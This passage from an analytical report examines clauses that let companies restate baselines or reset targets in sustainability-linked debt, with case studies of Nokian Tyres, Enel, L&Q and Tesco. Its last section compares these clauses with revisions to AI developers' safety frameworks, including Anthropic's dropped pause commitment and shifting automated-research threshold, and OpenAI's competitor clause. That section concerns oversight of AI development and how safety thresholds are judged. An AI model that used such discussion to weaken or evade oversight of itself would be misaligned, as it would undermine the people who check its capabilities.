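| Reorg, loans | European leveraged loans with sustainability terms | 2022 | More than two-thirds of loans |
| Reorg, bonds | European high-yield sustainability-linked bonds | 2021 to June 2023 | Fewer than half in 2021, nearly all in early 2023 |
| BloombergNEF, in InvestmentNews | 111 sustainability-linked bonds | Published July 2023 | Examples, no count |
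| CMS | 215 bonds in Europe and Japan | January 2020 to December 2024 | Described, no count |

In the loans that Reorg reviewed, the clause typically gave the parties 45 days to negotiate and let a majority of lenders approve the change. If they could not agree, the margin adjustment usually ended. Such a clause may make targets easier to change, because without it a lender could argue that an easier target amounts to a cut in margin and so needs every affected lender's consent. Fewer than a third of the loans lacked the clause, and their targets may therefore be the hardest to change.

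Few of the loans required an external verifier to review a change, but 58% of those with KPI targets required one to confirm the borrower's results. LMA's *A Year in Review*, which uses Reorg's data, puts that share at 70% for 2023. Outside checks were becoming more common, but mainly on whether borrowers had met their targets. One loan let the sustainability coordinator agree to certain changes after the majority of lenders had rejected the original proposal.

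For bonds, Reorg distinguishes amendment clauses, which let the issuer change the KPI or target, from exclusion clauses, which let it keep the target but remove an event's effect from its results. If the cement maker bought a competitor, it could use an amendment clause to raise its target in tonnes, or an exclusion clause to leave the competitor's kilns out of its 2030 figure. All the high-yield issuers of early 2023 except the drugmaker Teva had amendment clauses, and more than half of the bonds required a verifier to review amendments. Exclusion clauses appeared in 26% of bonds in 2021, 67% in 2022 and about 60% in the first half of 2023. None of the 2023 exclusion clauses required a verifier.

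Excluding an acquired company can be fair, since it shows what the original business achieved. But the clauses can also cover changes in regulation. An issuer could estimate how many tonnes a new law had added to its emissions and subtract them to meet its target, without anyone outside the company checking the estimate. Investors might find this harder to notice than a reset, because the target would stay the same.

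These percentages come from very few contracts. European companies sold six high-yield sustainability-linked bonds in 2022 and five in the first half of 2023, so the fall from 67% to 60% is a change from four bonds out of six to three out of five. Reorg warns that the small number of deals could distort its figures. The increase since 2021 is more convincing because it is large and there were 15 deals in the first half of that year alone.

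BloombergNEF studied 111 bonds and found that issuers could redeem a quarter of them before any penalty applied. A company that expects to miss its target could therefore avoid the penalty without changing the target. Maia Godemer, the study's author, also found clauses that let companies adjust their targets after issue, but the published summary doesn't give the number of bonds that have them.

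The CMS guide covers the longest period. Its chapter on penalties, *Impacts on the characteristics of the financing* (2025), says that bond terms "may include recalculation clauses" but doesn't say what share of bonds have them. It does give shares for other terms, reporting that more than half of the bonds apply the penalty if the issuer fails to measure its KPI or publish the required report. The chapter also says that amended targets must remain ambitious. That is good practice, but Legrand's clause shows that not every contract expressly requires it.

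Reorg's July 2023 figures therefore appear to be the latest published count for bonds. There is even less information on the United States, where nobody tracks leveraged loans as closely as in Europe, according to King & Spalding's *Drafting Guidance for Sustainability Linked Loans and Sustainability Structuring Engagement Letter*. Reorg's samples also cover riskier borrowers, so they may not represent companies such as Legrand.

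### How often borrowers and lenders renegotiate

Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Lending*, come closer than counts of clauses do to measuring how many borrowers have made the changes their contracts allow. They identified 1,831 sustainability-linked loans from 2016 to 2021 and compared the revolving credit facilities among them with similar ordinary ones. Borrowers and lenders renegotiated 26% of the facilities in this comparison before maturity, and the sustainability-linked ones were no more likely to be renegotiated.

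The study's 26% figure covers renegotiations of any kind. Most could have concerned the loan's size or maturity, so the figure doesn't show how many borrowers changed their targets.

Among loans whose KPIs were public, the chance of renegotiation fell by 6.3 percentage points when the borrower's ESG score improved by one standard deviation. Kim and colleagues suggest that borrowers whose scores improved were content with the discounts they earned. However, the discount in their example is at most 0.05 percentage points, which seems too small to matter much. The result would also fit if companies that were falling behind asked for easier targets. Deciding between these explanations would require data on which terms changed.

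Ordinary loans provide a benchmark. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loans that US public companies took out between 1996 and 2005. They searched each borrower's regulatory filings for the first change to the loan's amount, interest margin or maturity. Of the loans whose outcome they could observe, the parties renegotiated about 75% before maturity. The share was over 90% for loans of more than a year and 96% for loans of more than three years.

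These renegotiations typically came early, after about 44% of the loan's planned life, and fewer than 18% were connected to a default or a breach of the loan's financial conditions. They usually happened because something had changed since signing, such as the borrower's creditworthiness, its investment opportunities or the cost of raising money elsewhere. On average the margin moved up or down by 0.64 percentage points, many times the size of a typical sustainability adjustment. In *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, Roberts later included repeat renegotiations and found that the typical bank loan was renegotiated five times, or once every nine months.

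The figure for revolving facilities in *ESG Lending* is much lower, probably because of timing as well as different data. More than half of the sustainable lending in that study dates from 2021, so many of the loans may have been too new to need changing. The older research still makes it hard to treat renegotiation itself as a sign of bad faith.

But Roberts and Sufi would not have counted a target reset. They left out amendments that did not change the amount, margin or maturity, and interest changes that followed automatically from the original contract. A reset changes only which of the agreed margins the borrower is likely to pay. The 90% figure therefore shows how readily lenders and borrowers revise financial terms, but doesn't measure how often they would revise a climate target.

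### Why renegotiation can benefit both sides

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every possible future. All long contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything and some events are too hard to define or prove. When something unexpected happens, the original terms may prevent a deal that would leave every party better off.

Suppose the cement maker's loan limits its spending on acquisitions. Two years later, a competitor comes up for sale. Buying it would add €30 million to the company's value but cost the lenders €3 million by increasing their risk. If the lenders waive the limit for a fee of €5 million, the company gains €25 million and the lenders gain €2 million. No contract signed two years earlier could have set the right waiver fee for that purchase.

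Roberts and Sufi point out that either side can refuse to renegotiate, so a change that both accept must leave each at least as well off as it would have been without an agreement. *Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations* finds that companies that renegotiated had stock returns 13% higher over the next three years than similar companies that did not, and 20% higher over five years, which is some evidence that the benefits last. However, lenders may be more willing to renegotiate with a company whose prospects are improving, which might explain part of the difference.

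This argument supports restating a baseline after an acquisition, since the parties could not have known which business the borrower would buy. It gives less support to canceling a premium when the borrower is about to miss its target. A premium is a transfer from the borrower to the lenders, so the lenders lose whatever the borrower saves. Both sides can gain from an easier target only if it brings some benefit other than the saved premium.

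If borrowers and banks both gain from an easier target, the most likely source of that gain is the sustainability-linked label. Kim and colleagues found that, including fees, sustainability-linked loans cost borrowers 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points more than comparable ordinary loans. In Reorg's sample of European leveraged loans, meeting every target usually reduced the margin by 0.075 to 0.10 percentage points. The two samples differ, but they suggest that many borrowers pay more for the label than they could earn back in discounts. If banks value the label too, both sides can gain by agreeing on an easier target instead of declassifying the loan, which would remove the label.

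The chance to renegotiate can also weaken the original incentive. Roberts and Sufi discuss this problem for struggling borrowers. A lender may threaten to close a company that performs badly, but will probably back down if the closure would hurt the lender too. A borrower that expects this has less reason to perform. Similarly, a company that expects its banks to ease the target before the test date has less reason to start cutting emissions early.

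### The public's missing vote

The incomplete-contracts argument counts only the gains of those who sign the contract. This is reasonable for most loan terms, but greenhouse gas emissions also harm people outside it. Let *b* be the borrower's gain from a change, *l* the lenders' gain and *d* the harm to everyone else. If the two sides can compensate each other, then:

the parties agree if *b* + *l* > 0

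the change benefits society as a whole if *b* + *l* − *d* > 0

Suppose the large cement maker, which emitted 10.0 million tonnes in 2024, persuades its lenders to lower the required cut for 2030 from 30% to 20%. It saves €20 million on new equipment and pays the lenders €1 million more than they lose from the easier target. The company and its lenders together gain €20 million. But the company can emit 8.0 million tonnes and still meet the target, instead of 7.0 million. If it emitted the extra million tonnes and each did €50 of damage, the public would lose €50 million in 2030 alone, so the reset would leave society €30 million worse off.

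This example assumes that the company would have made the full cut if the target had stayed in place, but penalties are usually so small that it might not have. A company facing a €250,000 premium would save money by missing the target and keeping its €20 million. The reset would then not change emissions, but it would remove the miss from the record. The public would lose information that could help customers, investors or regulators put pressure on the company.

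Outsiders often lack the information they would need to notice a reset. Kim and colleagues searched loan databases, press coverage and company reports, and for 37% of the loans they found no public statement of a measurable KPI or of how it affected the price. These borrowers' ESG scores later fell by about 1.8 points compared with similar companies, while borrowers with public KPIs had no such decline.

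The authors consider the secretive loans greenwashing. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove that secrecy caused the decline, since companies that already expected to do worse may have chosen to publish less. *Sustainable finance put to the data test* (De Novellis, 2026) describes a more recent study of nearly 4,000 syndicated loans, in which sustainability-linked loans brought no significant environmental improvement on average. They seemed to work only when their targets were well designed, measurable and relevant to the business.

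### Whether investors charge for weak terms

Bond investors could discourage loose clauses by demanding a higher interest rate from issuers that use them. This would partly protect the public, even though investors would be acting in their own interest. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, by Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, is the largest study of how contract terms affect bond prices. It covers bonds issued from 2019 to 2025, with 561 in the main sample at issuance and more than 800 in the later monthly data. The study's outcome variable is the credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand over a risk-free rate.

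Bonds with a step-up had spreads about 0.49 percentage points lower than similar bonds without one. Among bonds in general, the size of the step-up was not reliably associated with the spread. The authors conclude that investors care about whether a binding penalty exists, but not about its exact size.

The difference of 0.49 points seems too large to be the value of the step-up. The median step-up in the sample was 0.10 points, and it would apply only if the issuer missed its target, usually for part of the bond's life. Companies that offer step-ups may be safer in ways the study's controls for currency, sector and year do not capture. The comparison group is also mixed. According to CMS, only about half of bonds have a step-up, and many of the others instead require a payment to a charity, a purchase of carbon credits or a premium to investors. The authors acknowledge that issuers choose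 their contract terms, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

Long and colleagues also recorded whether issuers reported being on track. Of the 531 bond-years (one bond in one year) they could classify, 58% were not on track. These issuers may still catch up before the test date, but many would have a motive to ask for an easier target. Spreads moved no differently after bad news than after good news, so investors barely seemed to care. There was some sign that investors disliked missing reviews, since an issuer's spread rose by about 0.17 points when it had not published one by the assumed deadline, but another test of missing reports found no clear effect.

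None of the study's variables captures recalculation. Its enforceability measure adds up penalties, external assurance and reporting duties, while its precision measure covers numerical targets, deadlines and measurement methods. A bond could score highly on both even if its issuer had a broad right to change the target unilaterally. A reset could also move a bond from "not on track" to "on track" in the data without any fall in emissions. The study therefore does not test whether investors charge for recalculation clauses.

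Evidence on overpricing gives some reason to doubt that they do. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined a sample of 336 bonds from December 2018 to February 2022. For each bond, they calculated what it would be worth if the issuer were certain to meet its target (*L*) and if it were certain to miss and pay the penalty (*U*). They then compared these values with the issue price (*P*):

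mispricing = (*P* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

Suppose a bond is worth €100 without the penalty and €100.80 if investors are certain to receive it. At an issue price of €101, investors pay €1 extra for a penalty worth at most €0.80, a ratio of 1.25. For 36% of the bonds, the ratio was above 1, meaning that investors paid more than the bond would be worth even with a certain penalty. A right to reset the target can only make the penalty less likely, so it is unlikely that these buyers demanded much compensation for that right.

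Berrada and colleagues are more positive about the bonds' environmental effect. They found that companies that had issued the bonds then reduced their emissions intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that had not. This is the best evidence in these studies that sustainability-linked debt can accompany real improvement, though companies may have issued the bonds because they already planned to cut emissions.

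Researchers could test investors' attitudes directly by comparing the spreads of similar bonds with and without a recalculation clause, and by separating clauses that require an outside review from those that do not. They could test for self-serving resets by checking whether resets are most common among issuers that are behind schedule and close to the test date. Even if the pattern were strong, judging whether a particular company's change was justified would require the old and new targets, the reason for the change and the company's results on both bases.

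## Recorded cases of restated baselines and reset targets

Nokian Tyres, a Finnish tire maker, restated both baselines of a €100 million bond on 28 April 2026, two days before its deadline for reporting whether it had met the targets. It met both targets on the new baselines, but on the old ones it would have missed one and paid a higher interest rate. The company has published the old and new baselines, the reason for the change and the results, which is most of what an outsider needs to judge the restatement.

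### Nokian Tyres' restatement

Nokian Tyres' EUR 100 million sustainability-linked bond pays 5.125% a year and runs from June 2023 to June 2028. The prospectus, *Listing of EUR 100,000,000 senior unsecured sustainability-linked notes* (2023), sets two targets for the end of 2025, both measured per ton of tires produced against a 2022 baseline. The company had to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 25% and the Scope 3 emissions from the use of its tires by 7%. Tires cause emissions in use because their rolling resistance makes vehicles burn more fuel.

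Missing either target would have raised the coupon by 0.375 percentage points for the bond's last two years. That would have cost the company €750,000, compared with about €25.6 million of ordinary interest over five years.

Nokian Tyres left Russia in March 2023, so its 2025 results excluded the Russian operations that its 2022 baselines had included. The company therefore removed those operations from the baselines and kept the required percentage cuts the same (Nokian Tyres, 2026). The table shows the effect in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per ton of tires. The company published the baselines, the required cuts and the cuts from the restated baselines, and the other figures are calculated from those.

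| | Scope 1 and 2 | Use of tires (Scope 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Required cut by the end of 2025 | 25% | 7% |
| Original baseline | 0.42 | 23.71 |
| Highest level allowed, original baseline | 0.315 | 22.05 |
| Restated baseline | 0.22 | 28.61 |
| Highest level allowed, restated baseline | 0.165 | 26.61 |
| 2025 result | About 0.12 | About 23.2 |
| Cut from original baseline | About 72% | About 2% |
| Cut from restated baseline | 47% | 19% |

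The company passed the Scope 1 and 2 test on either baseline, but it passed the tire-use test only on the restated baseline. Rounding in the 19% figure is too small to change that.

The sale of the Russian factory moved the two baselines in opposite directions because each is an average across factories, weighted by output. Whatever its share of output, the factory must have been above the group average for Scope 1 and 2 emissions per ton of tires and below it for emissions from tire use. As a hypothetical example, if it had made half of the group's tires by weight in 2022, its Scope 1 and 2 emissions would have been 0.62 tonnes per ton of tires, almost three times the figure for the rest of the group. Its emissions from tire use would have been 18.8 tonnes per ton, about a third less than the rest.

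There is a good case for the restatement. When the company sold the bond, its remaining business was already 48% below the original Scope 1 and 2 baseline, so it could have met the 25% target without cutting emissions further. Its tire-use emissions were 21% above the original baseline, so it would have had to cut them by 23% to meet a target that the bond describes as a 7% cut. The company also restated both baselines, including the one that favored it, which roughly halved the Scope 1 and 2 emissions that the bond allowed.

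The company could have used the right baselines from the start, because it completed its exit from Russia on 30 March 2023, 11 weeks before it issued the bond. The prospectus gives the company's 2022 sales both with Russia (€1,776 million) and without it (€1,351 million), but it gives the emissions baselines only with Russia included.

The prospectus warned investors that the company was recalibrating its Scope 1 and 2 targets with SBTi because of its exit from Russia. For tire use, the company told them it did not expect the exit to have any material implications. Three years later, the restatement raised the tire-use baseline by 21%. The 2023 expectation may simply have been wrong. The company now calls the Russian operations the "main driver" of the restatement, so there may also be other causes, which it does not name.

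The timing also raises a legal question. The terms require a recalculation if a qualifying event "occurs on or before the Testing Date", which was 31 December 2025, and a sale in March 2023 literally meets that description. A bondholder could reply that a clause about later changes should not cover a sale completed before the bond existed. The company might answer that including a business it no longer owned in the baseline was an error, since discovering a significant error also triggers a recalculation.

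None of this shows why the company waited until 2026. The terms set no deadline for recalculating, and the company may have wanted to make the change alongside its final results. But a restatement in 2023 would have been more convincing, because nobody knew then which baseline would lead to a pass.

### Who approved the change, and on what evidence

The company made the decision without a bondholder vote, as the recalculation clause allows, and announced it through the Helsinki stock exchange. The clause requires the change to be in line with the targets' initial level of ambition, which Legrand's clause does not expressly require. The company must also recalculate in good faith, stay consistent with its sustainability strategy, and form a reasonable opinion that the change has no material adverse effect on bondholders.

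The last of these conditions is hard to apply here. An investor with €100,000 of the bond would have received €750 more under the original baseline. Investors lost nothing if they were promised a 7% cut in the continuing business's emissions, because it cut them by 19%, but they lost the whole step-up if they were promised a reduction to 22.05 tonnes. The unchanged percentages and the recalculation clause support the first reading, but the company's 2023 statement about tire use gave investors some reason to rely on the second.

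An external verifier assured the new baselines. The company chooses the verifier, which must be an internationally recognized auditor or assurance provider. The verifier's report must cover both the recalculation event and the new figures, though only with limited assurance. This check is stronger than in many bonds, since the verifier could in principle refuse to accept that an event had occurred. The bond would then have counted as missing its targets, because its terms treat any reservation in the verifier's report as a miss.

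The terms did not require a new second party opinion. Sustainalytics had called the original targets ambitious partly because they improved on the company's past performance, but the 2022 figure used as the starting point included Russia. On the restated baseline, the company beat the 7% target by 12 percentage points and came close to the 20% cut that its financing framework sets for 2030. The 7% target may therefore have been too easy for the remaining business. The 2030 targets don't affect the bond's price, because the bond matures in 2028.

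The figure that decided the test is also an estimate. According to Nokian Tyres' *Sustainability Statement*, the company calculates emissions from tire use entirely from secondary data. It applies an average factor to all passenger car tires and uses its own formula for other types, based partly on the machinery's likely fuel use. A modest change in these assumptions could move the result by more than the 7% the bond required.

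SBTi now provides less of an outside check on this KPI than it did when the company sold the bond. In 2023 the company had an SBTi-validated target for tire use. The new targets SBTi approved in 2024 leave out tire use, on the grounds that vehicles' emissions accounts already include it. The company's framework still requires any recalculated target to stay within its SBTi-validated trajectory, but there is no current SBTi target for tire use to compare it with.

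Total emissions from tire use rose by about 10% between 2022 and 2025, from 6.42 to 7.09 million tonnes. The bond permits this because its KPI is emissions per ton of tires.

### A smaller correction to the data

Nokian Tyres also corrected its Scope 1 and 2 figures for earlier years in its sustainability statement, after obtaining better data in 2025. The correction concerns the group's total emissions, not the bond's KPIs. The table shows the figures before and after the correction.

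| Group Scope 1 and 2 emissions, tonnes | 2022 | 2024 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 32,368 | 22,998 | 29% |
| As corrected | 31,680 | 21,642 | 32% |

The correction lowered the 2022 figure by 2% and the 2024 figure by 6%, so the measured cut grew by almost three percentage points. Nothing suggests that the company chose the new data to increase the cut. But a bond with a 30% target for 2024 would have missed it before the correction and met it afterward. The 2% change in the baseline is also well below the usual 5% threshold for restatement, and the company's own framework makes recalculation optional below that level.

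### Issuers that missed and paid

Enel had a right to change its targets after major acquisitions or disposals, but it paid the step-up when it missed a 2023 target for Scope 1 emissions per unit of electricity generated. In April 2024 the company notified investors that the coupons on five bonds worth €5.75 billion would rise by 0.25 percentage points (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The miss also affected dollar bonds worth $4.75 billion. According to IPE, it affected ten bonds in all, about a third of the €29.5 billion of sustainability-linked bonds that Enel had issued.

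The increase is roughly €14 million a year on the euro bonds and $12 million on the dollar bonds. Energy Connects' *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* reported that the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute had estimated a total of $27 million before the miss. The article linked the expected miss to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and noted that Greece's Public Power Corporation had already missed a similar target. On the reported terms, Enel would have had little basis for a reset, because an energy crisis is not an acquisition or a disposal.

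Investors took the miss calmly. An Enel bond linked to the missed target outperformed a comparable bond without the link that day because its coupon was about to rise. Josephine Richardson, the institute's head of research, welcomed the miss as evidence that targets can be ambitious and that a step-up can protect investors. But one investor told IPE that such events might weaken companies' motivation to perform. Leung (2024), in an analysis for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, found that the extra interest would be insignificant for a company of Enel's size. This helps explain Enel's decision to pay and means that other large issuers could do the same.

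Enel's targets also differ from those of Nokian Tyres because they are fixed levels, with no baseline to restate. A later bond, described in a company announcement on FinancialReports, requires emissions of no more than 130 grams per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2025. If a company met such a target by selling high-emitting plants, only a tougher target would protect investors. Suppose a utility generates 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year at an average of 150 grams, and then sells coal plants that generate 10 billion of those at 900 grams. Its average falls to about 111 grams and it meets the target, although the plants are still running under another owner.

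Enel has since begun to avoid this risk in another way, by issuing bonds without sustainability targets. It sold $4.5 billion of them and described the sale as a move away from sustainability-linked debt, according to PV Tech's *Enel issues US$4.5 billion bond, says it ‘no longer needs’ sustainability financing*. The company said renewable sources supplied 73% of its energy mix in 2024, up from 41% in 2015. The old bonds are unchanged, but as they mature, fewer investors have a promise from the company about its emissions.

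The UK housing association L&Q is a smaller example. It missed its target of cutting Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% from a 2020 baseline. Energy Connects' *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed* reported that the coupon on £300 million of its bonds rose from 2% to 2.125% as a result, costing it £375,000 a year. L&Q said its emissions had risen partly because it temporarily stopped buying renewable electricity when energy prices soared in 2022. Some other issuers had wanted relief for this kind of shock, but L&Q recorded the miss.

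L&Q's explanation also shows how much the accounting method can affect results. A company can calculate Scope 2 emissions from the electricity it has contracted to buy (the market-based method) or from the average mix of the local grid (the location-based method). A pause in buying renewable electricity raises only the market-based figure. If L&Q's terms had let it switch to the location-based method, it could have removed the effect of the pause from its results, though it might still have missed the target.

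The two methods can give very different results. Between 2022 and 2025, Nokian Tyres' Scope 2 emissions fell by 78% on the market-based method and rose by 25% on the location-based one, as the company bought more renewable energy and opened a factory in Romania. Its bond has specified the market-based method since 2023, so the company did not gain by changing methods. A borrower whose contract did not specify a method could gain far more by choosing the favorable one than from most restatements.

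### What the public can see

On 2 July 2026 the UK supermarket group Tesco confirmed that it had met the emissions condition on €750 million of notes due in 2029, so the interest rate stays at 0.375%. Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition* gives a result of 68%, against a required 60%, and refers investors to the group's sustainability and assurance reports. It does not mention whether Tesco restated its baseline before the test, which makes this case harder to assess than any of those above.

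Tesco's margin makes this less important than it was for Nokian Tyres. After a 68% cut, emissions are 32% of the baseline. If Tesco had restated its baseline and left the latest year's emissions unchanged, the restatement would have turned a miss into a pass only if it had raised the baseline by more than 25%. But a bondholder who read only the notice could not tell which baseline Tesco had used, and if the reported cut had been 61%, they could not have ruled out that a restatement decided the result.

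Public notices record misses more clearly than restatements. A miss changes what the issuer pays, so the issuer has to tell bondholders, and journalists usually report it. An issuer can restate a baseline years before the test, when the change has no immediate effect on what it pays. Legrand's 2024 changes, for example, came more than six years before its test date, and nobody will know whether they mattered until the 2030 results.

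Issuers that use their recalculation clauses may have better reasons than most. In 2023, Latham & Watkins described recalculation policies as fairly prevalent, but warned that the terms need to be balanced for an issuer to avoid accusations of greenwashing when it invokes them. A company with a weak case might prefer to pay a small step-up instead. Nokian Tyres had a stronger case because the mismatch in its baselines was real and easy to explain, so its restatement may be a poor guide to how other issuers would use the same right.

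Loans are much less visible than bonds. Nokian Tyres signed a €100 million loan with sustainability targets in May 2019, due in 2024, so it also left Russia during the life of that loan. Any change to the loan's targets would have been between the company and its lender, and the bond's duty to notify investors would not have applied. Enel publishes the result for its emissions KPI in a single document, *Statement on KPI#1*, which covers its sustainability-linked loans, currency derivatives and bonds. Anyone can read the result, but they would also need each loan's target and amendments to know whether Enel had met it. Large US companies often file their credit agreements with the securities regulator, which is how AMD's terms became public. Private companies and most European borrowers have no equivalent duty.

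## How AI developers' safety commitments have been revised

Changes to AI developers' safety commitments are easier to follow than changes to most sustainability-linked loans, because the developers publish them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that describes which dangerous capabilities they look for in their models and what safeguards they plan in response. All three have revised their frameworks, sometimes substantially. But these are company policies, so there is no lender to charge more interest after a missed target or vote on changes. The revisions therefore show what developers change and how they justify it, but not what they would do if a lender could reject the changes.

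### Who can change a framework

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic must record the differences in a changelog, but it can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and the new version does not have to be as demanding as the old one.

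Anthropic (2026) keeps earlier versions of its safety commitments on its website, so outsiders can compare old and new requirements themselves. It provides marked-up comparisons for several versions, but not for the complete rewrite of February 2026.

The trust cannot veto amendments, but it has some influence through the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. However, the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

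The trust has a stronger right when Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. Both the board and the trust must then approve the company's risk assessment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But the policy itself grants this right, so the board could remove it after only consulting the trust. AMD's lenders had better protection, because changing their voting rules required the consent of every lender that would be worse off.

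### Anthropic's promise to hold back

The most important revision concerned when Anthropic would stop training or deploying a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures on its own.

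Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, it said, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

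Both points can be right. A pause by one company might well do little good, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it dropped the commitment. It could have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation. Instead it reversed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to hold back unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, it must delay its most capable models in only two cases:

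- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but Anthropic itself would make that decision. In sustainability-linked debt, this change would be called a reset, because the company now has to do less to keep its commitment.

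Anthropic had earlier revised some requirements after failing to meet them. When it released Version 2.0 in October 2024, the company disclosed four shortfalls in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish a required safety margin, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and a company with something to hide would not have published the misses. Still, a lender should be wary of a borrower that responds to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

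Version 2.2, issued in May 2025, in effect narrowed the scope of Anthropic's security standard. Previously, the only people Anthropic did not have to secure certain models against were highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on employees stealing a model. The company brought the standard into force later that month, so it narrowed the requirement shortly before it first had to meet it.

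### A threshold that kept moving

The policy's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a definition. It concerns AI that speeds up AI development, which could make other dangerous capabilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds: AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The complete rewrite took effect two weeks later. Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold. A company reaches the current threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

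Doubling has a precise meaning here. If capabilities normally grow by a factor of *g* in a year, then:

progress at double the normal pace = *g*² in one year

In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so *g* is 9. At double that pace, the factor would be 81. Anthropic compares the actual pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Outsiders cannot fully check either baseline.

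Anthropic has revised this test twice since February. In April it specified that progress itself must double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If the pace would otherwise have halved because easy improvements had run out, and AI tools kept it steady, one could fairly say the tools had doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself, and that a steady pace might stay steady. This reason is sensible, but both revisions ruled out a reading under which the company would have reached the threshold sooner.

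The July revision took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models for its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report has a section on the policy changes, including the new threshold. Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the unredacted report and Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

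*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures, just short of a doubling. In the policy's example, that would be growth by a factor of 76 instead of 81. If Anthropic had estimated the baseline pace just 1.5% lower, the same progress would have counted as a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed, and nothing shows that the July revision decided the result. Calculating the result under both the April and July definitions would settle that question, as Nokian Tyres' two baselines did for its bond.

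Anthropic then declared, in an amendment of 10 November 2026 to the prospectus for its stock market listing, that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The declaration is good evidence that Anthropic did not adjust the definition simply to avoid the threshold, although a company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose such a decision.

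It is less clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Some of the policy's strictest duties, including outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply only once an individual model crosses the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed it. The company could therefore have met the threshold without having a model subject to those duties. Anthropic is still evaluating the implications.

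### When a competitor moves first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective".

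These conditions are better than those in many bonds, including Legrand's, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The last condition also sets a minimum that can change, since the natural comparison is with the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the main points of criticism of the new framework. If every developer had a similar clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

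The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), required the company to track persuasion as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. The 2025 version dropped persuasion from the list, in effect removing a KPI. OpenAI considered persuasion better handled through usage rules for its products and wider social measures. Critics told Fortune that the change made a mandatory test for disinformation risks voluntary. Usage rules can limit what customers do with a persuasive model, but they do not measure how persuasive it is, so OpenAI could no longer be held to a result.

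Google DeepMind similarly qualified its commitments in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it sets no conditions the company must meet first. It is also hard to tell when the company has missed a commitment, since it never fully promised these safeguards.

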